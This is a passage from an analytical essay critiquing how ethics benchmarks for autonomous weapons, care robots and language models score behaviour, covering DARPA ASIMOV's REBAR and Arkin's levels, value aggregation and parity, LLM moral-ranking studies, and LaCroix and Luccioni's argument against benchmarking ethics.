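A drone that passed everything in both runs would have a level of 30. So the drone in the example gained ten points by failing the easiest item once. Applying the same rules to other combinations of failures gives this:

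| Result over two runs | Level | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest observable once | 40 | 83% |
| Fails the easiest observable twice | 50 | 67% |
| Passes only the hardest observable, both times | 80 | 33% |

If the easiest observable is recognising a person standing in the open, a drone that never recognises such a person scores 20 points higher than one that always does.

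Diller and colleagues report two numbers because they want to track successes and failures separately at each step of the graph, and because repeated runs give the pass rate some statistical weight. This is reasonable, and nobody who reads both numbers would mistake a level of 80 with a 33% pass rate for a good result. But buyers like to set minimum requirements. A contract that required a level of at least 40 and a pass rate of at least 80% would accept the drone that made a mistake and reject the one that made none.

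The level also depends heavily on which scenes the testers choose. Apart from the small adjustment, a drone that makes no mistakes gets a level equal to the average difficulty of its scenes. If it passes a set of scenes rated 80, its level is 80. If the testers then add an equal number of scenes rated 20 and it passes those too, its level drops to 50. Two drones' levels are therefore comparable only if both flew the same scenes.

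Testers could score a drone by the highest difficulty at which it passes, say, 95% of its runs, provided that it also does so at every lower difficulty. Failing a run could then never raise the drone's score, just as knocking off a low bar never improves a high jumper's result.

A smaller problem is that the general formula for the pass rate doesn't match the worked example. The formula counts how many of a node's immediate branches have a score. In the second run both behaviours have one, so the formula would give the attribute a pass rate of 100%, and the failure would disappear one level above where it happened. The example counts observables instead and gets two out of three. The example's method is clearly better, but a programmer who followed the formula would build a benchmark that hides failures. Diller and colleagues also give no rule for including a run in the average when the drone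 fails everything and so has no score. If testers left such runs out, a drone's worst flights would not lower its level.

### Whether the difficulty is ethical

The difficulty ratings come from a table that testers prepare for each observable. The published example, for vehicle recognition, covers rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the number of hours from solar noon. Like the rain in REBAR's tension scale, all four affect how well a drone can see, not how hard it is to decide what to do.

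Recognising a vehicle at dusk from 6,000 metres, in the worst rain and fog on the scale, rates 100, even if the drone is unarmed and counting wrecks in an empty desert. Recognising a missile launcher parked beside a school bus from 500 metres, at noon on a clear day, rates 10, although deciding whether to attack the launcher is among the hardest decisions of its kind.

This is quite different from what the programme asked for. DARPA wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex engagements, rather than how well they detect and classify objects, and to let testers assess ethical performance independently of technical performance. One way it suggested to make scenarios harder was to change the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire.

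REBAR's defenders could reply that the vehicle table is only a basic illustration, since users can replace its factors and other observables can have tables about people instead of weather. Testers can also switch off the drone's own vision and feed it perfect information, but that makes the problem worse for a table like this one. Fog doesn't affect a drone that has perfect information about every vehicle, so scenes rated 10 and 100 are the same test for it.

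REBAR's method of combining the factors causes another problem. An observable's difficulty in a scene is the lowest rating among its factors. Diller and colleagues give the example of a flight five hours from solar noon at 3,000 metres, with a rain level of 1 and a fog level of 2. The light rain has the lowest rating, 20, so the difficulty is 20. They reason that a success can certify a drone only up to the difficulty of the mildest condition it faced. For example, a drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog at noon has not shown that it could find one at dusk.

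Using the lowest rating as a scene's difficulty makes sense as a way to avoid giving too much credit for a success. However, solar noon always rates 10, so a scene at solar noon with the heaviest rain, the thickest fog and the drone six kilometres up has a difficulty of 10 out of 100, the same as a clear noon at low altitude. Failures ought to be treated the opposite way. Missing a bus in sunshine is more alarming than missing it in a storm, but both could be recorded as failures at difficulty 10. Testers could partly fix this by using the highest rating for failures.

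Switching to factors about people would not remove the flaw. If a table included both crowd density and the crowd's distance from the target, one child standing right beside a radar vehicle would count as an easy case because the crowd density would be low.

CoVar, another ASIMOV contractor, is trying a different way to rate difficulty. *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems* (Oxford, 2025) describes CoVar's framework, Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems (GEARS). GEARS represents a scenario and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of things and the relations between them, and CoVar plans to derive ratings of ethical challenge from those graphs. Such a graph could record both that a radar stands next to a school and that the commander wants the radar destroyed today, so a rating could in principle rise with the conflict between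 those two facts. That rating would be a closer measure of ethical difficulty than fog is. However, Oxford's report contains no formula or result that would justify CoVar's phrase "mathematics of ethics".

CoVar's team also uses the Falcon simulator, according to Military Embedded Systems, so the two teams could rate the same thousand scenes and compare their rankings. Agreement wouldn't prove much, but if one method ranked the school near the top and the other near the bottom, at least one of them would be measuring something other than ethical difficulty.

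### What the drone experiment found

Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a fairly simple program for a quadrotor drone. The drone receives an intelligence report of a target's rough location, flies there and sweeps the area back and forth. It marks the target once it has detected an object with sufficient confidence, observed it from several viewpoints and given it the same label in consecutive frames.

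The team created 215 configurations, which fell into 12 levels of difficulty. They report varying the direction of approach, concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. The values they list allow only 72 combinations, so something else must have varied too. The listed factors are much more closely related to the ethics of the mission than rain and altitude are.

The drone was good at recognising civilians and their vehicles, enemy personnel and vehicles, and objects in general, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it had a low pass rate for holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in configurations with low ethical difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy this drone where civilians are likely to be present.

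The "low" rating may be misleading, because an easy rating can hide one very hard condition. Still, the drone recognised bystanders well, so poor vision probably isn't the explanation. It apparently saw the people and marked the target anyway. The drone would have scored very well on a test that only counted targets found, but REBAR showed that it was unsafe around civilians and roughly where the fault lay. This is the best evidence so far that the framework is useful.

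None of the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for marking a target involves people nearby, so an engineer who read the design could have predicted the result. They tested only one drone program. A next experiment could add a rule that makes the drone hold back when a person is within a certain distance, then run both versions through the same scenes. Without a test like this, it remains unclear whether REBAR's levels would rank the version with the rule above the one without it.

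The experiment also gives a strong reason to report separate scores instead of one total. Suppose a radar vehicle is standing beside a queue of people, and the mission counts as accomplished only if the drone marks the vehicle. A drone that marks it passes on the mission and fails on bystanders, while a drone that holds back does the reverse. Both have a combined pass rate of 50%, so a commander about to fly one of them over a town could not tell from that figure which one it was.

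A serious failure can be almost invisible in the scores higher up the graph. If a drone passes 134 observables in every run and always fails the one about marking targets near people, its overall pass rate is 99.3%, counting each observable once. Diller and colleagues could warn against deploying their drone because they looked at individual attributes. They published results for five of the 43 attributes and gave no overall level for any of the five principles, which was probably the more informative choice. Weighting the items differently might help, but research on weights can start by assuming that good measures already exist, as *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) does.

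Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that building and updating the graph and writing the programs that read the logs take a lot of work from people who understand both robotics and the field in which the robot will operate. They think generative AI might eventually do part of this work, but they regard that as an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that simulation can't establish whether a physical kill switch works or whether the drone would withstand physical tampering by an enemy. This is a considerable gap, because DARPA's own example of a reliable system is one that can shut down when it misbehaves, and a drone could score very well under "reliable" before anyone had tested its physical switch.

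### Arguing that a weapon is ethical

Safety engineers used assurance cases to judge complex systems long before anyone proposed ethical readiness levels. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system will be acceptable in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Britain required such cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics.

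Porter and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The main claim is that using the taxis this way would be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy them. Supporting claims address who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, how the taxis limit people's control over their lives, and whether these benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed. The reasons in an assurance case are defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them. If residents showed that the taxis kept blocking the only step-free route to a clinic, the claim about fair distribution would lose its support, and so would the main claim.

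Arkin and colleagues cite this work as one basis for their method of grading autonomous weapons. Their method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Since nobody can prove that directly, they break it down into claims about the five principles, and then into smaller claims, until they can use observations from a simulation as evidence. They store this structure in what they call an Ethics Knowledge Graph.

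This looks much like REBAR's graph, but failure affects an argument differently. When evidence contradicts a claim that the conclusion needs, the conclusion loses support, and dropping the weakest claim does not make it stronger. If Arkin and colleagues keep to that logic, a failure should never raise a weapon's level.

Unlike Porter and colleagues, they want to derive the levels quantitatively from the graph. Porter and colleagues meant their framework to support human deliberation, and insisted that it was not a procedure for computers to automate or for people to work through mechanically. Computers are needed to process thousands of simulated flights, but somebody still has to judge whether those flights are good evidence for the claim above them in the graph. A calculated number makes it easy to forget that anyone made that judgement.

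The final level depends on ethical difficulty, ethical capability and ethical activity. Difficulty describes the mission, capability describes the weapon based on its specifications, design and test records, and activity describes what the weapon does in the simulation. Arkin and colleagues score difficulty and capability before the first simulated flight and do not change them afterwards. They do not specify how the three combine. If capability counts for a lot, a weapon with strong records could reach a high level despite behaving badly in the simulation.

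### A percentage improvement on legality

Arkin and colleagues illustrate their approach with an armed drone on a fixed flight path. The drone may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside zones that commanders designated in advance. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a single stationary taxi is to the south. The drone's controller then tries to attack.

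The weapon would get a separate number for each principle. Under "responsible", a 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means minimal compliance with the law, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for "increasing percentage improvements" over that baseline.

A weapon can also earn letters for going beyond the law. It earns an A for double intention, the principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce civilian casualties, even at some disadvantage to itself. In the convoy example, that might mean waiting until the vehicles have passed the hospital, at the risk of losing them. It earns a B for honour and a D for helping with difficult choices, such as what to do about a child soldier whom the law would permit a soldier to shoot in self-defence.

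The letter C stands for "Jus ad Bellum assurance". *Jus ad bellum* is the question of whether a war is justified, which no test of a drone over a convoy could answer. Arkin and colleagues may have meant the long-term effects of an attack on the surviving population, which they discuss elsewhere. The letters are otherwise a good idea, since each stands for something different and people are unlikely to average them.

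The numbers are harder to understand. An attack on the convoy is either lawful or unlawful, so one lawful attack can't be 20% more lawful than another. Arkin and colleagues don't explain what the percentage is measured against, and they publish no level for the convoy.

It could refer to the share of simulated attacks that are lawful, but that reading is hard to square with level 1, "minimal legal compliance". If level 1 means that all attacks are lawful, the share can't improve any further. If level 1 allows some unlawful attacks, the name doesn't fit.

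It could also refer to harm. Suppose a lawyer decided that the attack would be lawful with up to ten expected civilian deaths, and the drone found a way to do it with five. Most people would understand and welcome that as a 50% improvement. However, the law on proportionate force does not set a number of permitted deaths, so the lawyer would have to make one up. If a more permissive lawyer chose twenty, the same attack would be a 75% improvement. This version would also reward the drone for what the letter A is supposed to recognise.

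A third possibility is a margin of safety. One drone might attack when it estimates a 90% chance that the vehicles are military, while another might wait until its estimate reaches 99%. This is probably the most workable reading, because testers can check how often the vehicles are military when a drone gives a 99% estimate. But it measures the quality of the drone's information, and a drone can correctly identify the convoy with certainty and still fail to take the hospital into account.

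Whatever the percentage means, a 0 in one run should override the scores from the others. If a drone earns a 2 in 999 simulated attacks and destroys the hospital in the thousandth, averaging the runs gives it a level of 1.998, which any summary would round to 2. Giving the whole use a 0 after a single unlawful attack would prevent this, but with enough runs almost any weapon would probably end up at 0.

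## Combining several values into one number

A buyer choosing between two drones would like one ethical level for each. Testing produces several results for each drone, such as how well it spared bystanders, followed its orders and protected its own side. Somebody has to combine these results, and the method they use can determine which drone ranks higher.

### What a single scale requires

A tester can put options or systems on one scale only if the comparisons between them are complete and transitive. Completeness means that any two can be compared, so either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If both conditions hold for a list of systems, the tester can number them so that a better system always has a higher number. Any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2,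 3 is no more correct than 1, 50, 51.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure of transitivity with a program that chooses among three targets of equal military value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy an important religious site. If the program judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it might give a sensible justification for each judgement, but no assignment of one number to each target can match all three judgements.

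Such a cycle makes the program's choice arbitrary, because it depends on the order of the comparisons. If the program first compares A with B and then compares the better one with C, it attacks C. If it starts with B and C, it attacks A.

### Values that may not have a ranking

Completeness is harder to defend than it looks. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on giving AI systems human values, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no weights for them can be correct. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, attributes a weaker claim to Berlin, that such values cannot all be fully achieved together. She also points out that things without a common unit can still be ranked, since people can judge one better than another without saying by how much. An ordinal level needs only a ranking, so the lack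 of a common unit doesn't by itself rule it out.

A more serious challenge is the small-improvement argument, which *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) credits to Ronald de Sousa. Suppose that neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a philosopher is better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career slightly better. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would now be better than the philosophical one. Many people don't think it is, so for them the original careers were not equal either.

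Suppose one care robot prevents more missed doses, another is more respectful when patients refuse, and the nurses think neither is better. To reflect this, both robots get the same score, say 50. The maker of the first robot then improves it so that it prevents one more missed dose a year. The improved robot must score more than 50, which ranks it above the second robot. But the nurses may still think neither is better, and no set of single scores can express all of these judgements.

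Perhaps one robot really is better and the nurses can't tell which. Chang answers this kind of objection with the example of a choice between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both knows everything relevant to which tastes better to her, and can still find that neither tastes better, even after a slight improvement to the tea. That answer is less convincing for robots, because their effects on patients are much harder to know than a taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that other philosophers think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and has borderline cases.

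Chang herself thinks the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A long series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, connects the bad one to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of those small steps made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither is more creative and they are not equal. A single score can't represent this relation, because one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

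In practice, people trade these values off anyway. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Few people would say that she has misjudged the value of life. A care home that decides how often its robot repeats a reminder is also trading health against autonomy.

This is a good reason to make the trade-offs openly, but it doesn't prove that a ranking exists. A person can reasonably pick an option that is not worse than the others, even if it isn't the best. People also limit which trades they will make. Chang suggests that someone who refuses to sell a friendship for money may accept a high enough price, and would happily pay to gain a friend. A weighted sum has no such limits, because a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another.

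Many tests hide the problem by forcing a choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data for training AI generally cannot mark two options as incomparable. Some models decline to choose when allowed to. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), the Gemini Flash models and phi-4 gave no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their responses. Those responses may have been sensible or merely evasive, but a forced choice would have turned them into a ranking.

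### Averages, minimums, thresholds and profiles

Even if every value has a clear order of levels, combining the levels is risky. Suppose testers grade two systems on three principles. System A gets levels 2, 2 and 9, and system B gets 4, 4 and 4. A has the higher average, 4.33 against 4.

Replacing each level with its square root keeps the levels in the same order, since a 9 becomes a 3 and a 4 becomes a 2, but B now has the higher average, 2.00 against 1.94. On an ordinal scale, nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, so the square roots are as legitimate as the original levels, and the winner depends on an arbitrary choice between the two.

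Other ways of combining levels have different faults, which are easier to see with a third system, C, at levels 3, 9 and 9:

| Rule | A (2, 2, 9) | B (4, 4, 4) | C (3, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.33 | 4 | 7 |
| Average of square roots | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| At least 3 on every principle | fails | passes | passes |
| At least 4 on every principle | fails | passes | fails |

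The minimum ranks systems in the same order even if testers relabel all the levels in the same way. It also means that excellent record-keeping can't make up for terrible conduct towards civilians, provided failures count, which they don't under REBAR's rule. But it assumes that a 4 for "responsible" is as good as a 4 for "traceable", and it ignores everything above the lowest level. Most buyers would at least hesitate before choosing B over C.

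If testers set a separate threshold for each principle, they never have to compare a level of one principle with a level of another. Thresholds suit conduct that good performance elsewhere should not excuse, such as attacking people who are surrendering. However, someone has to decide where to set each threshold, and once a drone meets it, the manufacturer has little reason to improve further.

A profile reports all the levels. C is at least as good as A on every principle and better on two, so a buyer can reject A without choosing any weights. The profile doesn't settle whether B or C is better, but it shows the buyer the trade-off: C is much better than B on two principles and one level worse on the third.

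Clear wins like C's over A become rare as the list gets longer. If levels were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems is better on everything would be 1 in 4 with three principles, 1 in 16 with five, and about 1 in 4 trillion with the 43 attributes that Diller and colleagues derived for their drone. Real attributes overlap, so clear wins are more likely than this, but 43 numbers are still too many to compare when choosing a drone. A sensible compromise would be to set thresholds for the worst conduct and publish a short profile of the rest.

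### Weights from simulated missions

A commander can't judge every ethical trade-off in a huge number of simulated situations, so Akay and colleagues propose that the simulation itself should set a weight for each attribute it measures, such as the risk to troops. It would then return a few options for the commander to choose from.

Their idea is that an attribute deserves more weight if its variance, the spread of its results around their average, differs between options. An attribute with a similar variance for every option should get less. Their simplest method has three steps:

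1. For each attribute, divide its variance under one option by the total of its variances under all options. This gives a share, p, for each option.
2. Calculate the attribute's entropy, which measures how evenly those shares are spread: E = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).
3. Divide the attribute's entropy by the total entropy of all attributes. The result is its weight.

In their example, an autonomous weapon operates in two kinds of scenario, and the computer ranks the scenarios by how suitable they are for using the weapon. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking. A higher "proportionality" figure means that an attack is more likely to be permitted.

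| Attribute | Scenario 1: average (variance) | Scenario 2: average (variance) | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection | 15 (7.0) | 8 (2.5) | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Proportionality | 4 (1.0) | 10 (4.0) | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Scenario 1 scores 9.94 (0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4) and scenario 2 scores 8.92. The method therefore favours using the weapon in scenario 1, where the proportionality figure is much lower.

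But the formula does the opposite of what Akay and colleagues intended. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so an attribute with the same variance under every option gets the most weight. In the example, variance differs between scenarios by a factor of 4 for proportionality and only 2.8 for force protection, yet force protection gets more weight. An easy fix is to subtract each entropy from 1, its maximum with two options, before calculating the weights. Proportionality then gets a weight of 0.62 and force protection 0.38, and scenario 2 scores higher, by about 9.2 to 8.2.

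In another of their methods, an expert estimates the shares in advance, and an attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the estimate. The expert in the example was nearly right about force protection and less accurate about proportionality, so the weights became 0.07 and 0.93, and scenario 2 ranked first. Akay and colleagues take the change as evidence that human judgement matters. However, this method gives more weight to attributes the expert predicted badly, whether or not they are important. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality perfectly, its weight would have been zero.

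Weighting by variance can reduce the weight given to deaths, which is its oddest consequence. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every scenario, "casualties contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight". If every option kills exactly 50 people, the deaths can't help anyone choose between them, but giving them a high weight would do no harm either, since it would change every option's total by the same amount.

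Some options can also kill more people than others even when casualties have a low variance under each one. One plan might kill about 40 people in every run and another about 60, and the 20 fewer deaths may be the best reason to choose the first. If every option kills a great many people, the commander may need to reject them all, which a ranking of the options can't show.

Akay and colleagues' main safeguard is that the decision maker must first agree that each measure is an acceptable stand-in for what it represents and that its range reflects its importance. The commander's choice of range can change the result even though the computer calculates the weights. If someone doubled every proportionality figure in the example, the weights would stay at 0.54 and 0.46, because the shares of variance would not change. But the totals would become 11.8 and 13.5, and scenario 2 would win.

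The commander also makes the final choice, but only from the options that remain after the weighting. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's estimates. No commander would then review the result before the weapon acted on it.

### Testing whether language models have a ranking

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five language models can rank moral wrongs. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restricting someone's freedom, and violating purity or sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which situation was morally worse, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They did this with six sets of descriptions, ranging from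 more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

A choice set fits a single ranking if, in all 21 pairs, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Of the 60 sets, 36 did. Only 8 fitted a ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair. A model might instead draw on several transitive rankings and switch between them from choice to choice. Wasson and colleagues consider such a mixture a reasonable aim for a model that serves people with different moral views, but only 13 sets fitted a mixture.

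These results are much better than chance. Choosing at random from each pair would produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. Its choices fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and decisively in 6 of those.

The rankings depended heavily on the order of presentation, though. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Two neighbouring wrongs changing places was enough to count as a change, but some changes were much larger. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongs. With the order reversed, Grok ranked it sixth, below a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

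Averaging each model's 12 sets hid nearly all of this. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people in an earlier experiment had done. None of the 12 separate sets from Google's Gemini fitted a mixture, but their average did.

A small invented example shows how this happens. A model compares wrongs A, B and C in two orders of presentation:

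| Probability that the model judges | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B worse than C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A worse than C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

In the original order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two gives the ranking A, B, C, which doesn't match the model's choices in either order.

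Averaging over both orders of the answers is reasonable because it cancels out any tendency to favour the first or second. If that tendency were the only problem, the average might recover the model's real ranking. But a system in use is given each case in only one order, and its operator can't tell from the average what it will do then.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives more support to mixtures. It also uses forced choices, including dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. Both findings can be right, because a mixture may predict choices better than the alternatives without matching all the probabilities in a set.

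Wasson and colleagues treat a ranking as necessary but not sufficient for one kind of moral competence, the ability to weigh wrongs against each other, because a model could rank wrongs by the length of their descriptions. But if Chang is right about parity, even the need for a complete ranking is doubtful. Someone who thinks two wrongs are on a par and has to pick one might always pick the first, so her choice would depend on the order in which the wrongs are presented. That could excuse inconsistent choices in some of the close cases, but hardly in the squirrel case.

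The test also has practical limits. The researchers used only the first token, or piece of text, that each model produced with reasoning switched off. They questioned the five models between January and April 2026, and all are older than today's best. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. People, not models, classified the descriptions and rated their severity. In every set, the physical harms were more severe than the disloyal acts, which may partly explain why they ranked so differently.

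Reasoning probably makes models' preferences more consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about possible outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. As a statement improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it. The full-size GPT-5.4 met that requirement in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 54.1% to 74.3%. Even a tiny drop in likelihood counted as a failure, so the inconsistency may be milder than these figures suggest. But parity between options can't justify it, because improving an option shouldn't make it lose to an alternative it used to beat.

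### How models judge several acts together

A single score for a person's or a system's conduct also has to combine good acts with bad ones. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten language models do this when they judge people. The models first compared people described by one act each, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. The models then compared people described by two acts. They made 29,134 choices in all.

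Adding the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the people, so simple addition works fairly well. But all ten models gave higher ratings to people with one extreme virtue (such as rushing into a burning building to save a stranger) and one minor wrong (such as punching a friend in an argument) than to people with two minor virtues, even though the two groups had almost the same summed ratings. The difference was small, an average of 35 points. In chess, a player with a 35-point lead wins about 55% of the time.

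The models had to choose one person and couldn't declare a tie. Nobody had more than two acts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were adding or averaging. A model that averages would rate someone who saved a stranger's life lower if she had also returned a lost wallet, while a model that adds would rate her higher.

Zhang and colleagues also gave 25 people five of these comparisons, each between a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and a person with two minor virtues. All ten models favoured the same person in each comparison. The human participants agreed with the models only 62% of the time, and two participants agreed with each other about half the time, as expected by chance. A benchmark that scored models against human opinion on these questions would have to treat the answer of a majority as small as 56% as correct.

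## The standard that behaviour is judged against

Before anyone can score a system's behaviour, someone has to decide which behaviour is correct. That standard may come from a survey, a panel of philosophers, a treaty or a company's own rules. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argued in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, so none of these sources can produce a real measure of ethics.

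### Why ethics might be impossible to benchmark

Travis LaCroix is a philosopher and Sasha Luccioni is an AI researcher. They wrote their argument as a draft in 2022, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in 2025. In the published version, LaCroix and Luccioni reason roughly like this:

1. A benchmark needs a "ground truth", meaning correct answers to compare with a system's outputs.
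2. For ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and people would need a way to know those facts.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any such facts.
4. Even if there are, a system in the real world can meet an endless variety of situations, and no fixed set of data can include them all.

Philosophers call the belief in such facts moral realism. To a realist, "murder is wrong" is true whatever a society thinks about murder. Emotivists think that the sentence expresses a feeling, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that people who say it are trying to state a fact but always fail, because there are no objective values. Without taking sides, LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if realism is false, an ethics benchmark has no standard to measure against, and that if realism is true, real situations are still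 too varied for the benchmark to work.

In their draft, LaCroix and Luccioni called the question of how ethical a system's decisions are "incoherent". They softened this in the published version to "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)", so people who ask the question may only be taking a disputed theory for granted. They also added a reply to an objection about unicorns and conceded that it might be possible to benchmark social conventions.

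A benchmark needs correct answers, but those answers don't have to be true independently of what people think. Teachers can mark the spelling of "accommodate" right or wrong, even though it has two m's only because English speakers settled on that spelling. A similar objection is that software can learn to tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist, so an ethics benchmark may not need moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that pictures of unicorns are real and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn. They say that if there are no moral facts, data can be accurate only about things like people's preferences, values or conventions.

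But people agree about some moral cases at least as firmly as they agree about unicorns. They would probably disagree more about whether a white goat with one horn is a unicorn than about whether a nurse who burns a patient for fun is acting wrongly. Rejecting moral realism doesn't require giving up on correct answers, either. Simon Blackburn, one of the philosophers they cite, thinks people project their attitudes onto the world, yet he has spent much of his career defending the right to call moral claims true.

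The step from "philosophers disagree" to "impossible" is the weakest part of the argument. If nobody knows whether realism is true, we shouldn't assume that an ethics benchmark is possible, but that doesn't show that one is impossible. Philosophers also disagree about whether numbers exist, yet teachers can still mark arithmetic. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly reply that people agree about sums but disagree about abortion. The obstacle would then be disagreement about cases, and some cases cause far less disagreement than others. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, credits Alasdair MacIntyre with observing that people agree surprisingly often about ethics in practice, even while philosophers disagree about theory.

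Testers could therefore build a benchmark from cases on which almost everyone agrees. A care robot should not hit a patient who refuses her tablets, and a drone should not attack a playground to test its aim. A system that failed such a test would be unacceptable on nearly any moral view, but one that passed could still behave badly in other situations. Wide agreement can also be wrong. For long periods, most people with the power to write such a test would have accepted slavery. The score would measure agreement with present opinion, but buyers could still use it to reject the worst systems.

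The endless variety of situations is a problem for every test. A driving examiner can't watch a learner in every kind of storm, but other drivers can still learn something from the licence. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the stakes are different. A chess program that fails in a strange position loses a game, while a machine that fails in a strange situation on a road or a battlefield may kill someone. The higher stakes are a good reason not to treat a high score as permission to use a weapon, but they don't make the score meaningless. The same concern would apply just as much to a test of the weapon's brakes.

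LaCroix and Luccioni also argue, more narrowly, that researchers shouldn't call a system ethical without saying what they mean by "ethical", and this conclusion still holds. They imagine a car company that trains a vehicle on survey answers, scores highly against the same survey and advertises the car as more ethical than its competitor. The advertisement would mislead buyers whether or not moral realism is true.

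### Saying whose values

LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody. Anyone who claims that a system respects values then has to say which values and whose. The draft offers a template for such claims: "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C." The published version adds an account from economics, in which a person (the principal) delegates a task to a machine (the agent). The machine may fail the person because its objective differs from what the person wants, or because one of them has information that the other lacks.

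The choice of principal matters a great deal in a care home. The manager may want few calls to the physician at night, the daughter may want every dose taken, and the patient may want to be left alone. A robot could score 95% on the manager's values and much less on the patient's. A label that names the manager's values would at least warn the daughter that the score may not reflect her own.

The proposal helps less with deciding whose values should count. A militia could truthfully report that its drone aligns with the militia's values in 99% of attacks on a neighbouring village. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody still has to make the difficult choice of appropriate values, but the template has no place for that choice. Their argument that situations are too varied for a fixed sample of cases to show how ethical a robot is also applies to their own alternative. It would also mean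 that a fixed sample can't show how well the robot respects the patient's wishes.

### Dilemmas as test items

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) makes a separate claim about what goes into a test. Its example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should kill when a crash is unavoidable. Each scene has two outcomes, and the choice may be between passengers and pedestrians, young and old, or people of high and low social status. By 2018 the researchers had collected nearly 40 million data points. Players around the world tended to spare people over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old.

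Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, said the original purpose was to describe people's preferences. But a month after publishing the results, he and two of his co-authors proposed using the data in a voting system for ethical decisions. A tester could also use the data as a benchmark by counting how often a car's choice matches the majority's.

LaCroix objects that this uses survey answers in place of moral facts. If most players would save an executive before a homeless man, a car that gave both the same chance would score lower. What people say a car should do may be useful evidence about what it should do, but the two can differ. LaCroix grants that someone who rejects moral facts might reasonably use the survey to measure social acceptability, but he objects when researchers present the result as more than that.

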